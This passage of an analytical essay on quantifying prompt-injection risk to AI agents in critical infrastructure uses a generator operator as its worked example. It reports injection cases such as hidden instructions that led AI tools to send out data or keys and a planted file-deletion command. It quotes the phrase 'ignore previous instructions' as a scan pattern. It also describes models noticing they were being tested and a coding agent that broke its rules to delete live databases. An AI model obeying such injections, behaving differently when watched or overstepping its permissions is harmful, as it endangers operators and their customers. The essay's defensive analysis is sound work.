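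Anthropic's browser agent has become harder to hijack. In May 2026, attackers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts when it ran on Opus 4.8 without safeguards, and in 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives rates for Opus 5 of 3.7% without safeguards and zero with them. Fable 5.1's rates were 2.64% without safeguards and zero with them, but on a different set of scenarios.

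Other developers publish less information that a buyer could compare. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on one kind of connection to outside data. Detailed cards also need careful reading. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that Anthropic disclosed weaker blocking of prompt injection under a reassuring headline.

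### What zero successes can prove

Suppose the generator operator hires testers who make 300 independent attempts on the AI system, and every attempt fails. If the true success probability were 1% per try, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the probability is below about 1% per try. For n tries without a success, the bound is:

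**95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n**

A bound of 1% per try is less comforting than it sounds, because attackers can try again. If each try succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, then:

**probability of at least one success in m tries = 1 − (1 − q)^m**

An attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once if each try works 0.1% of the time, and a 99.996% chance if each works 1% of the time. The 300 tests without a successful attack are thus compatible with a system that a patient attacker would nearly always break. To show that an attacker with 1,000 tries has less than a 1% chance of success, the operator would need to show that q, the chance of success per try, is below about 0.001%. That would take about 300,000 tests without a successful attack, more than all the attempts in the 2026 competition, which participants spread over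 13 models.

Which version of the generator system is the better purchase can depend on how many attempts attackers make. The full version is better if p, the chance of a successful attack in a year, is below about 1.05%. If q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.1% and there is one attempt a year, then p is also 0.1% and the full version is better. If attackers come in campaigns of 1,000 attempts, the full version is better only if campaigns happen less than about once every 60 years.

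In practice, repeated attacks succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. In a Gray Swan test reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have succeeded in 38% of cases with ten and 99% with 100. This is probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others, and extra attempts on the hard ones rarely succeed. Successes were also concentrated in Anthropic's screen-control test, where all five successful attacks on Opus 5, out of 2,800 attempts, came in one of 14 scenarios.

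Clustering helps the defender against repeated tries, but it also weakens the tester's bound. Suppose the operator's 300 attempts were ten tries at each of 30 tasks, and each task is either breakable or not. The operator then effectively has closer to 30 observations than 300, and can conclude only that fewer than about 10% of tasks are breakable.

An operator can also stop a series of attacks by detecting it. Suppose each try succeeds with probability q, and the operator detects each failed try with probability d and then shuts the attacker out. An attacker with unlimited patience then succeeds with probability q / (q + (1 − q)d). If q is 0.1% and d is 5%, that is about 2%. Without detection, the attacker would eventually succeed. But the operator can only detect tries at its own plant. If an attacker practises on a commercial model at home and sends the plant only what worked there, the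 operator has nothing to detect until the final attack.

### Attackers do not draw at random

All of these bounds assume that the attacker's tries resemble the tester's. Suppose that one in a million messages takes control of the generator's AI every time. Testers who try 300 random messages will almost certainly miss these, and their bound of 1% will be correct for random messages. But an attacker who has found such a message will succeed on the first try.

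Attacks that beat a resistant model often work on other models too. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their collection that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and tried them on the others. The attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one system and use it on another whose owner has seen only failed attacks. PromptArmor, a security vendor with an interest in finding weaknesses, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one to have produced a successful attack on a version of Google's Gemini 4. If that is right, every earlier benchmark that included the model recorded no successful attacks on it.

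An AI system may also behave differently in a test than in real use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Google built an artificial copy of the web to test its browser agent and kept the real web addresses partly so that the model would not recognise a test, according to the company's *Mirror Dimension for Agents*. Nobody has shown that this effect makes injection scores too good, but it is another reason to doubt that the scores carry over to real use.

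In May 2026, government security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They warn that results from existing tests can change with small changes in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real conditions. The agencies write that these gaps make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible", but they still advise operators to test and to use the results to find weak points. Failed tests are solid evidence of weaknesses, but operators can infer little from a passed test about attacks the testers did not try.

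### Estimating what nobody has found

Statisticians have methods for estimating how much a search has missed. The best known is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Biologists use it for species that they have not yet caught. If a sample contains N observations, and n₁ species appear in it exactly once, then:

**probability that the next observation is a new species ≈ n₁ / N**

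A search that finds many species only once nearly missed them, which suggests that it missed others. Suppose the operator's testers record 200 successful attacks on the generator system and sort them into 12 kinds, four of which appear only once. The estimated probability that the next successful attack will be of a new kind is 4/200, or 2%. This would give the analysis a figure for unlisted attacks, which it otherwise lacks. The estimate doesn't cover how much damage those attacks could do or how many kinds remain.

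The estimate requires the next observation to come from the same process as the earlier ones, and a sensible way of counting them. The 2026 competition shows how much the counting can matter. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. The largest had 63 members, all from a single participant, and worked in 21 scenarios against nine models. That family looks thoroughly sampled if each attack counts as an observation, but it appears only once if each participant does. The contest might have missed it if that participant had not taken part.

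Across all five families, counting by attack gives a Good-Turing estimate of zero, because every family has at least six members. Counting by person gives 4/13, or 31%, because nine people contributed to one family and one person to each of the other four. Neither is a proper estimate, since the researchers kept only families that covered at least three scenarios. But an operator could use either count in good faith, and the two give very different answers.

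Another approach is to extrapolate from a small test to large-scale use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues ask a model many questions, repeating each one to measure how often it gets a harmful answer. They measure how the highest probability of a harmful answer to any one question rises with the number of questions, then extend that curve to the much larger number the model receives in use. Their forecasts worked across up to three orders of magnitude, so a test with thousands of questions could help predict failures across millions.

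This forecast can give an operator a good estimate of accidental failures, because ordinary users do not search for the worst question. It assumes that questions in use resemble those in the test. An attacker breaks that assumption by searching for failures, and breaks the Good-Turing assumption by avoiding the kinds of attack that the defender has already found and blocked. Fitting a curve to the first Gray Swan attacker's 2.68% against Opus 5 would have given no reason to expect the second one's 91%. An operator can still use both methods to reject a system without further testing if they predict many undiscovered flaws even under random testing.

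### Whether prompt injection can be fixed

The dispute over a permanent fix is partly about what would count as one. David C, writing for the NCSC, concluded that developers may never eliminate the weakness. The Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, takes a similar view. According to Help Net Security, its report says training helps but is not enough protection by itself.

Developers largely agree that prompt injection remains unsolved. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved, The Decoder reported. When Anthropic reduced the success rate of attacks on one of its agents to about 1%, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described the result as a meaningful risk and not a solution.

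The best evidence for optimism comes from recent results with Gray Swan's stronger attacker, which beat Opus 5 in 91% of attempts but failed in all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Training may therefore be able to achieve far more than older results suggested. However, those requests were not a random sample, because safety filters had already diverted about 64% of the traffic to the older model. Even if the requests had been random and independent, 2,826 failures would only put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the attacker's success rate per try. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 tries would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

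Musser and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that retraining a model to remove a weakness may be expensive and may make the model worse at its normal work.

Falling success rates are compatible with the NCSC's position, which is about whether defenders can be certain of stopping every attack, as programmers can with SQL injection. The generator operator only needs p to be below about 1%, but no current test can show this for an attacker who adapts and keeps trying.

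### Designs that assume the injection works

If nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore hidden instructions, engineers can restrict what happens when it follows them. Dziemian and colleagues recommend this because they found that the same attacks worked on models from several developers. They doubt that training each model separately will be enough, and call for designs that separate untrusted text from the decisions about what the agent does next.

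Debenedetti and colleagues describe one such design in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted documents and extracts facts, but cannot use tools. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any action that the rules forbid for data from that source. An instruction hidden in a document can still fool the second model, but it cannot add a step to the plan. The protected system completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. Microsoft's FIDES also controls the flow of information, and PYMNTS reports that the company designed it to block hidden instructions with fixed rules rather than a model's judgement.

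An attacker cannot defeat these guarantees by finding better wording, because they do not rest on a sample of attacks. The guarantees do depend on correct rules and software, which engineers can check by established methods. They do not ensure that the content of documents is true. If a supplier's report falsely states that a bearing is in good condition, the system may pass the statement on exactly as designed.

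In the generator example, the operator could let the AI read suppliers' reports but not connect it to the controls, which is the limited version. Alternatively, the operator could let the AI request a shutdown, which separate software would permit only if the plant's own sensor readings also showed a need for one. This arrangement lies between the two versions, and its safety depends on whether an attacker can also falsify the sensor readings. In both cases, the plant's engineers can inspect the wiring and permissions, so the operator doesn't have to predict how the AI would respond to every sentence an attacker might write.

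## How likely an attack is when attackers choose their targets

Testers can estimate how often an attempted attack succeeds, but the generator operator also needs to know how often anyone will try. Engineers can estimate the yearly probability of a storm from weather records, and it stays the same whatever they build. Attackers, however, can find out what an organisation has adopted, how well it has defended it and what a successful attack would be worth before they decide whether and when to attack. The operator's decision about adopting AI therefore affects how likely an attack is.

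This affects the choice between the two versions of the generator system. The original comparison used the same p for both, but the full version is a more attractive target because it controls the generator. Suppose the full version attracts three times as many attempts as the limited one, and that attempts on either succeed equally often. The full version is then the better choice only if p for the limited version is below about 0.34%, instead of 1.05%.

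### Defending one plant can move the attack to another

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the operator runs the full version at two plants, East and West. Each year there is a 20% chance that a criminal group attacks one of them. An attack succeeds 10% of the time at East and 8% at West, and a successful attack at either plant costs $40 million. The group prefers the easier target, so all past attacks were at East. For $0.3 million a year per plant, the operator can install a filter that cuts the success rate to 2%.

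| Filters installed | Yearly cost of filters | Filters plus expected loss, if the group stays at East | Filters plus expected loss, if the group picks the easier plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0.80m | $0.80m |
| East only | $0.3m | $0.46m | $0.94m |
| Both plants | $0.6m | $0.76m | $0.76m |

An analyst who assumes the group won't respond to defenses, just as a storm wouldn't, will recommend a filter at East only. The group then moves to West, which leaves the operator worse off than if it had done nothing. Filters at both plants are the best choice against a group that moves. They look even better if the group gives up when its chance of success falls to 2%, because the expected loss is then zero.

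The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) explains that analysts overstate the value of a defence if they ignore attackers' ability to switch targets, and understate it if they ignore deterrence.

### Threat × vulnerability × consequence

The calculation that goes wrong at East is a standard one in security work:

**risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence**

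The formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat means the probability of an attempt, so the product is the expected loss used so far. The US Department of Homeland Security applied the formula to both natural disasters and terrorism. The National Research Council found it sound for floods, where analysts have used it since nineteenth-century forecasts for the Thames, but not adequate for calculating terrorism risk. Terrorists may be more likely to attack a target because it is weak, while the chance of high water does not depend on the strength of the levee. The Council still considered the three factors a suitable way to organise the problem, but objected to multiplying them as if they were independent.

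Louis Anthony Cox had made a similar case two years earlier in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008). He objected that the formula leaves out correlations between its terms, that analysts cannot simply add up the resulting risks, and that the scores do not show how best to divide a defence budget.

Correlation alone can change the answer for the generator. Suppose a faulty update leaves the AI open to attack for a tenth of the year. Half the attempts made during that period succeed and none succeed at other times, so the average vulnerability is 5%. If there is a 20% chance of an attempt each year, the formula gives a p of 1%, just low enough to favour the full version. That figure is correct for an attacker who picks a day at random, but one who waits for the faulty update succeeds half the time, which raises p to 10%.

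Attackers can also learn things the defender does not know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine a terrorist choosing between attack A, with a 30% chance of success, and attack B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000. Since B is more likely to succeed, a defender who relies on conventional analysis would predict B and protect only that target.

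Now suppose the defender correctly estimates a 30% chance that A would work and a 60% chance that B would, but the terrorist can find out beforehand whether B would work. If it would, the terrorist chooses B. Otherwise the terrorist turns to A, which still has a 30% chance of success. Protecting B alone saves an average of 540,000 lives, while protecting both saves 576,000.

An attacker may be able to do this kind of research on an AI system cheaply, by practising on a commercial model at home. Brown and Cox suggest that such research can sometimes help the defender. If the terrorist can investigate both attacks, there is a 28% chance that neither would work and no attack takes place. They call this the lowest-risk case. It has the fewest attacks, but all of them succeed, so the expected toll without defences is 720,000 lives, compared with 600,000 when the terrorist has to guess. An operator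 who sees fewer attempts may therefore be facing better-prepared attackers.

A complete record of past attacks would not solve the problem. Brown and Cox give this invented record of successes:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

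Both groups of attackers succeed more often with B. A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because the elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who has only that row will strengthen the defences against A, and if this pushes the elite attackers towards B, their success rate will nearly double.

When analysts have no record of past attempts, they often ask experts to estimate the probability of one. Brown and Cox cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts' forecasts of political and military behaviour were slightly less useful than random guesses. According to the National Research Council, the Federal Emergency Management Agency had doubts about the threat estimates it used in some grant decisions, so it cut their weight from 0.20 to 0.10. This made the decisions depend less on guesses about attackers, but it did not improve the guesses.

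The formula can still work where past attack rates roughly predict future ones. Card fraud at a large bank comes close to this, as long as the bank keeps checking whether the fraudsters have changed their methods.

### Modelling the attacker's decision

Game theory replaces the fixed probability of an attempt with a model of the attacker's choice. In the simplest version, the defender moves first and the attacker sees the defence before choosing an attack. For each possible defence, the analyst works out which attack is best for the attacker and calculates the resulting loss. The defender then chooses the defence with the smallest loss. In the two-plant example, that defence is filters at both plants.

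To use game theory, the analyst needs to know each side's options, the chance that each attack succeeds, and what each outcome is worth to both sides. The standard version also assumes that the defender knows the attacker's goals and beliefs. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, call this unrealistic in cybersecurity, where attackers conceal that information. They add that game theory assumes unusually logical opponents and tends to lead to expensive defences, because it is based on the most damaging attack possible.

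Their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, takes the defender's side only. The analyst still imagines the attacker's decision, but treats the attacker's goals, resources and beliefs as uncertain and gives each a range of values with probabilities. For a defence d, the probability of attack a is then:

**P(a | d) = probability that a has the highest expected value for the attacker, given d**

A computer can estimate this by drawing thousands of imaginary attackers from those ranges, finding each one's best choice and counting how often that choice is a. The choices must include not attacking. The analyst can also allow for differences in how attackers think, for example by assuming that a third plan strategically and the rest do not.

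Suppose one criminal considers attacking the generator each year. An attempt costs $300,000 to prepare and succeeds 10% of the time. The operator does not know how much control of the full version would be worth to the criminal, who might use it for extortion, and treats every value from zero to $5 million as equally likely. An attempt pays only if the value is above $3 million, so the chance of an attempt is 40% and p is 4%. The full version then loses $0.8 million a year. If control of the limited version is worth at most $500,000, attacking it never pays, and the operator keeps the full $0.4 million from that version.

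The calculation is more informative than a guess at p because the operator can see why the two versions have different probabilities. But the answer depends heavily on the $5 million maximum. With a maximum of $3 million, the model predicts no attacks, and the full version is the better choice. The recommendation changes at a maximum of about $3.3 million, and the operator has no good way to tell whether the maximum is $3 million or $5 million.

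Banks and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker's choice is the hardest input to obtain. When no further information is available, they suggest a "non-informative" distribution, which favours no value over another. The operator's range already favoured no value, yet the result still depended on its upper limit.

A range of money values also assumes that the attacker wants money. A hostile state may want a power cut at the start of a war, and a prankster may want attention. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) notes that the defender has to assume a mathematical form for what the attacker values. *Adversarial classification* (2018), which applies this kind of analysis to attacks on machine learning, assumes an attacker who likes taking risks, with the strength of that preference left uncertain. Simulating more attackers of the listed kinds won't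 help if the operator has left out the kind who attacks.

Analysts also cannot easily check such models against experience. The National Research Council quotes JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US Defense Department, which concluded in 2009 that nobody can validate a predictive model of rare events that have never occurred. The models are more useful for comparing options. Under any of the money ranges above, the full version is at least as attractive to the criminal as the limited one, even though analysts cannot use the model to establish whether p is 0.5% or 5%.

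### What the available records count

Analysts can look for actual attacks in public collections of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports, so it misses attacks that nobody noticed or disclosed. It also includes accidents, which an analyst has to remove before counting attacks. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the American non-profit MITRE, includes researchers' demonstrations as well as criminal cases. Neither collection includes the number of AI systems in use, which an analyst would need to calculate an attack rate.

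Disclosed flaws in AI products show vulnerability more than threat. Help Net Security describes GeminiJack, in which instructions hidden in Google Docs or calendar entries made an AI search tool send company data to outsiders. Google later separated two of its products in response. In another demonstration, an AI coding assistant read a web page with hidden instructions and sent out code and access keys. An analyst who counted these demonstrations as attacks would overstate the threat. Disclosures can also understate vulnerability, because they leave out flaws that only attackers or vendors know about.

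Surveys can ask organisations whether anyone has attacked their AI, but the answers depend on what respondents notice and what they call an attack. Suppose 2% of organisations have suffered a successful attack and half of those noticed. If 10% of the other 98% report a blocked attempt or an odd chatbot answer as an attack, the survey's figure will be about 11%, more than five times the true one. A stricter question would remove most of the false reports but would still miss the attacks that nobody noticed. Surveys of AI use, like the 2025 one of US state technology chiefs, measure the number of targets, not the number of attackers.

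The best recent counts concern prompt injection on public web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025 for nearly 4,000 known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". Their review of the matches confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two more targeted sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, which the researchers sorted by apparent purpose, giving some more than one.

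| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing data | 4,093 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Many of these would not worry a power company. Website owners wrote thousands of them to protect their own content. Another 48 promoted job candidates, as the doctored CV did in the NCSC's example, and 157 contained commands, such as one to delete a database.

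Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages. Small models followed the hidden instruction in up to 8% of cases when they received the page as plain text. Commercial models with undisclosed designs followed it in 0.6% of cases across all formats. In six cases, a model flagged the injection but still followed it. The models only wrote summaries, so the test did not measure whether an agent would take a harmful action.

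An AI system that read 100,000 randomly chosen public pages a year would encounter an injected page slightly less than once a year. Even if it followed the hidden instructions 8% of the time, it would do so only about once in 15 years, most likely producing gibberish. The storm method works tolerably well for injections not aimed specifically at the operator. But it misses an attacker who writes a false maintenance report for one particular plant, since that document would never appear in a scan of the public web.

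The researchers call their count a lower bound. Their search could miss injections in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording, and it did not cover pages behind a login. A website can also hide an injection from the scanner by showing it only to AI visitors. *Fooling AI Agents*, a report by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes disguised and changing injections that a search for fixed phrases may miss.

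Google had the opposite problem when it scanned the web for known injections, because most of its early matches were harmless, such as research papers and blog posts about prompt injection. It used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false matches, SecurityWeek reported. The remaining matches included pranks, attempts to influence search results and some malicious instructions. One instruction was meant to delete all the files on a user's computer, though Google thought it unlikely to work, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Few of the injections used the advanced methods found in recent research.

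Malicious injections in Google's scans rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate they would triple in a year, but three months is a short period and the percentage does not show how many there were at the start. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several websites, which it took as a sign of organised tools. The templates may instead have been copied, since anyone can paste a well-known phrase into a web page.

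### Attacks that are not worth the trouble

Some researchers think laboratory work exaggerates the threat. The strongest case comes from *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report from RAND, an American research organisation. The report studied attacks meant to hide objects from military AI, for example by making image-recognition software overlook a vehicle. It found many of these attacks infeasible in the field, because the attacker would need to know a lot about the system and have a practical way to manipulate its input. Older methods that do not target the AI were often cheaper and more effective. The report concluded that such attacks posed less risk to the US military than the academic literature implied.

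An attack that works in a laboratory may therefore add almost nothing to p. If a criminal can already shut down the generator with a stolen password, an attack on the AI has to be easier, cheaper or more damaging to be worth attempting. Zhang and colleagues recommend estimating what an attack would cost the adversary and designing systems to raise that cost, for instance by combining several kinds of sensor. In the worked example above, raising the criminal's cost from $300,000 to $500,000 would deter every attacker in the operator's range.

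The RAND conclusion was about hiding objects and is much weaker for AI agents that read text. Prompt injection requires little technical knowledge, as members of the public showed by succeeding at it in the 2026 competition. Attackers also have more to gain from hijacking an agent than from fooling an image classifier.

A physical attack on a camera system is still as hard to carry out as it was in 2022. RAND's findings are somewhat reassuring for a hospital that uses AI only to read its own X-rays, but much less so for a utility whose agent reads email from strangers and can operate equipment.

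### Why there are few recorded attacks

One explanation for the small number of serious recorded attacks is that critical systems are fairly safe. Attackers may have easier methods, or operators may have given AI too little control to make it worth attacking. But people do attack machine learning. Musser and colleagues point out that spammers have tried to evade automated filters for decades, and participants in their 2022 workshop expected attacks to concentrate where attackers could gain money or strategic advantage. If serious attacks are rare because AI controls too little, the attack rate could rise as operators connect AI to more equipment, as they would in the full version of the generator system.

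Poor detection would produce the same record. Suppose ten attacks on AI in power plants succeed each year. If operators recognise one in five as an attack and disclose a quarter of those, one case becomes public every two years. The problem is already serious for ordinary industrial systems. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that too many operators cannot tell after an incident whether the cause was an attack, a malfunction or a mistake. Companies with thorough monitoring of their industrial equipment detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. Lee runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring. Better-run companies may also buy more monitoring and recover faster for other reasons. His point about diagnosis is still plausible, and an AI system that makes its own decisions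 gives investigators one more possible cause to rule out.

Attackers may also be waiting to act. Lee reports that the group KAMACITE spent months mapping the systems that control physical equipment across US infrastructure. Another group, ELECTRUM, attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016, and in December 2025 it attacked Polish energy installations, including systems that manage renewable power. Lee does not describe these as attacks on AI, but they show that some groups prepare long before they cause damage. Operators are already adopting AI to optimise the kind of equipment ELECTRUM hit in Poland.

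An operator can partly tell these explanations apart. If engineers keep good logs, investigate every unexplained shutdown and find no manipulation, it is less likely that attacks have gone undetected. Signs that someone has been copying configuration files or mapping the controls would suggest that an attacker is preparing. Finding no such signs is weaker evidence that nobody is preparing, because an attacker may have practised entirely on a copy of the AI outside the plant.

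## How much damage an attack could do, including damage to others

Of the three numbers in the expected loss, damage is usually the one an adopter can estimate best. The generator operator's engineers know what equipment the AI can reach, how the generator could break and how long a replacement would take to arrive, even though they cannot see an attacker's plans. The operator can also reduce damage more reliably than it can change the other two numbers, because removing one of the AI's permissions limits the damage even from attacks that nobody has thought of. But operators tend to leave a large gap in the estimate by counting only their own losses and not those of their customers and other utilities.

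### What sets the size of the loss

In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's live databases in nine seconds. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), the backups were lost too, and the newest surviving copy was three months old. The agent's speed left nobody time to stop it, and the age of the surviving copy made recovery hard. Nobody had attacked the company. The agent broke its safety rules and used an access token whose excessive permissions made the deletion possible. But someone who had hijacked the agent could have used the same token to delete the same data, so the accident is a fair guide to the damage an attack would have done.

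When an attack interrupts a service, a simple formula covers most of the loss:

**damage = immediate damage + (days to notice + days to restore) × cost per day**

Suppose an attacker stops the generator without breaking it, and each day without it costs the operator $100,000. As a rough guide to how long the outage could last, Dragos reports that industrial companies take 42 days on average to contain ransomware, while well-monitored ones take five. A five-day outage would cost $0.5 million, and a 42-day outage would cost $4.2 million. The daily cost would be lower if staff could run the plant by hand in the meantime.

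A manual fallback can become less reliable over time, though. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* lists the loss of workers' skills among the weaknesses that may build up gradually and stay hidden until something fails. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to intervene in real time or reverse course. The damage from an attack on the generator's AI could therefore grow for years after adoption, even if the software never changed. An operator who relies on engineers to take over should check every year that they still can.

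### Limits that hold whatever the attack is

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a method for limiting damage without predicting the attack. Andrew Bochman and Sarah Freeman describe the method, called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, in *Countering Cyber Sabotage* (2021). Engineers start from the events the organisation could not tolerate and assume that a capable attacker will get into its systems. The laboratory's researchers had shown in a 2007 test that they could wreck a large diesel generator using only computer commands.

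The method has four steps, which the generator operator could apply as follows:

1. **Choose the events to prevent.** The worst one is a wrecked generator. Of the $40 million in damage, $22 million is for the replacement and $18 million is for 180 days without power to sell.
2. **Trace what the event depends on.** Engineers list the equipment, software, suppliers and accounts that could affect the generator, including the AI's connection to the controls.
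3. **Take the attacker's side.** They assume that the AI is already under hostile control and work out which of its permissions would let someone wreck the generator.
4. **Block those routes.** They prefer protections that no software can alter, and prepare to detect and recover from whatever gets through.

Suppose the operator installs a separate protective device, which the AI cannot adjust, to stop the generator before it can tear itself apart. The engineers judge that slower harm, such as running the machine with worn bearings, could still cost $10 million. If p is 1%, the device cuts the expected loss from $400,000 to $100,000 a year. At $50,000 a year, it is worth buying if p is above about 0.17%.

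Other limits work in a similar way, and each leaves something uncovered.

| Limit | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The AI sending commands to equipment | Bad advice, leaked data |
| Physical interlock | Operation outside safe bounds | Needless shutdowns, harm within those bounds |
| Isolation | Spread to other plants or systems | Damage at the plant itself |
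| Human approval | Actions that the person refuses | Actions that the person approves by mistake |

These limits hold only if engineers built them as described. A read-only limit is much stronger when it relies on hardware that can pass data in only one direction than when it relies on a software setting that an intruder could change. Forgotten connections are another weakness. Security chiefs in defence, energy, health, finance and information technology placed most of the risk in the "operating envelope" around a model rather than in the model itself, according to a summary of their reports by Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group. AI increasingly arrives inside purchased products without anyone deciding to deploy it, and agents often keep their credentials and data connections after their job has ended.

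Interlocks also need a safe state to fall back on. A generator can stop, but a ventilator has to keep a patient breathing, so a hospital needs a simpler machine or a nurse ready to take over. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI built to handle statistically predictable uncertainty struggles with cascading failures and crises beyond its training assumptions. They propose giving it bounded autonomy under one of four modes of human oversight, chosen according to the task's complexity, the level of risk and the severity of the consequences. An operator can judge at least the complexity and severity without knowing who might attack.

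### How much protection human approval gives

Human approval is the cheapest limit in the table to add, but also the hardest to rely on. In the limited version of the generator system, nothing happens unless the engineer acts. Suppose a vendor instead offers a version that can do everything the full one does once the engineer clicks "approve". If she catches 95% of malicious requests, the average damage from each is 5% of $40 million, or $2 million, which is the most the limited version could cause. If she catches only 70%, the average rises to $12 million. In either case, a single mistaken click would cause $40 million in damage.

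Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, simulated how that catch rate changes when an attacker exploits the person's trust. A simulated person who is right 90% of the time alone does ten tasks with an AI that is right 80% of the time. After each task, the program updates a trust score as a weighted average of the old score and the latest experience. The person accepts the AI's answer when the score is at least 0.7 and otherwise relies on their own judgement. The attacker chooses which of the ten answers to corrupt.

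The attacker did the most harm with two attacks, because frequent errors made the person stop listening to the AI, after which further attacks achieved nothing. The two attacks were most harmful when they came at the beginning and end, since correct answers in between restored the person's trust. Attacks did more damage when the researchers lowered the trust threshold, so that the person deferred to the AI more readily. Improving the person's accuracy helped more than improving the AI's.

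Fan and colleagues did not test real people, and they chose the formulas for trust themselves. Their attacker knows exactly how the person's trust works, which overstates the danger. They also assume that an attack never misleads the person directly, which understates the danger, because an engineer may see the same false sensor readings as the AI. They report an average score over ten equally important tasks, but an attacker who wants to wreck a generator needs the person to approve bad advice only once, and could let the AI give good advice for months before attacking.

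There is better evidence that people defer to machines in general. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the US advocacy group ARI, cites a review of 74 studies in healthcare, aviation and the military. The review found that human oversight deteriorates once an automated system offers an answer. That research was not about deliberate attacks, and studies of both deference and attacks are rare. Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers on attacks that fool AI models and found nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors.

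The operator can still make approval more useful. People check less under time pressure, so requests to change the generator's settings should not expire after thirty seconds. Fan and colleagues give the example of a driver who never sees the altered stop sign but feels the car accelerate and hits the brakes. The engineer similarly needs gauges whose readings do not pass through the AI. Even so, the operator should treat approval as lowering the probability of the $40 million loss, and rely on interlocks to reduce its size.

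### One flaw in a hundred utilities

The damage considered so far is at one plant. Suppose 100 utilities buy the full version, and each faces a 1% chance a year that someone compromises it. On average, one utility a year would then suffer a $40 million loss. How those losses are spread over the years depends on whether the utilities share a weakness.

If the compromises are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same year is:

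**P(10 or more) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 10 to 100 ≈ 0.000000076**

C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k utilities out of 100. The result is about one in 13 million. At the other extreme, all 100 systems contain the same flaw, and each year there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds it and uses it against all of them. All 100 would then fail together, at a cost of $4 billion.

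| | Independent weaknesses | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance for each utility | 1% | 1% |
| Average yearly loss, all utilities | $40m | $40m |
| Chance of no compromise anywhere in a year | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more in a year | About 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |

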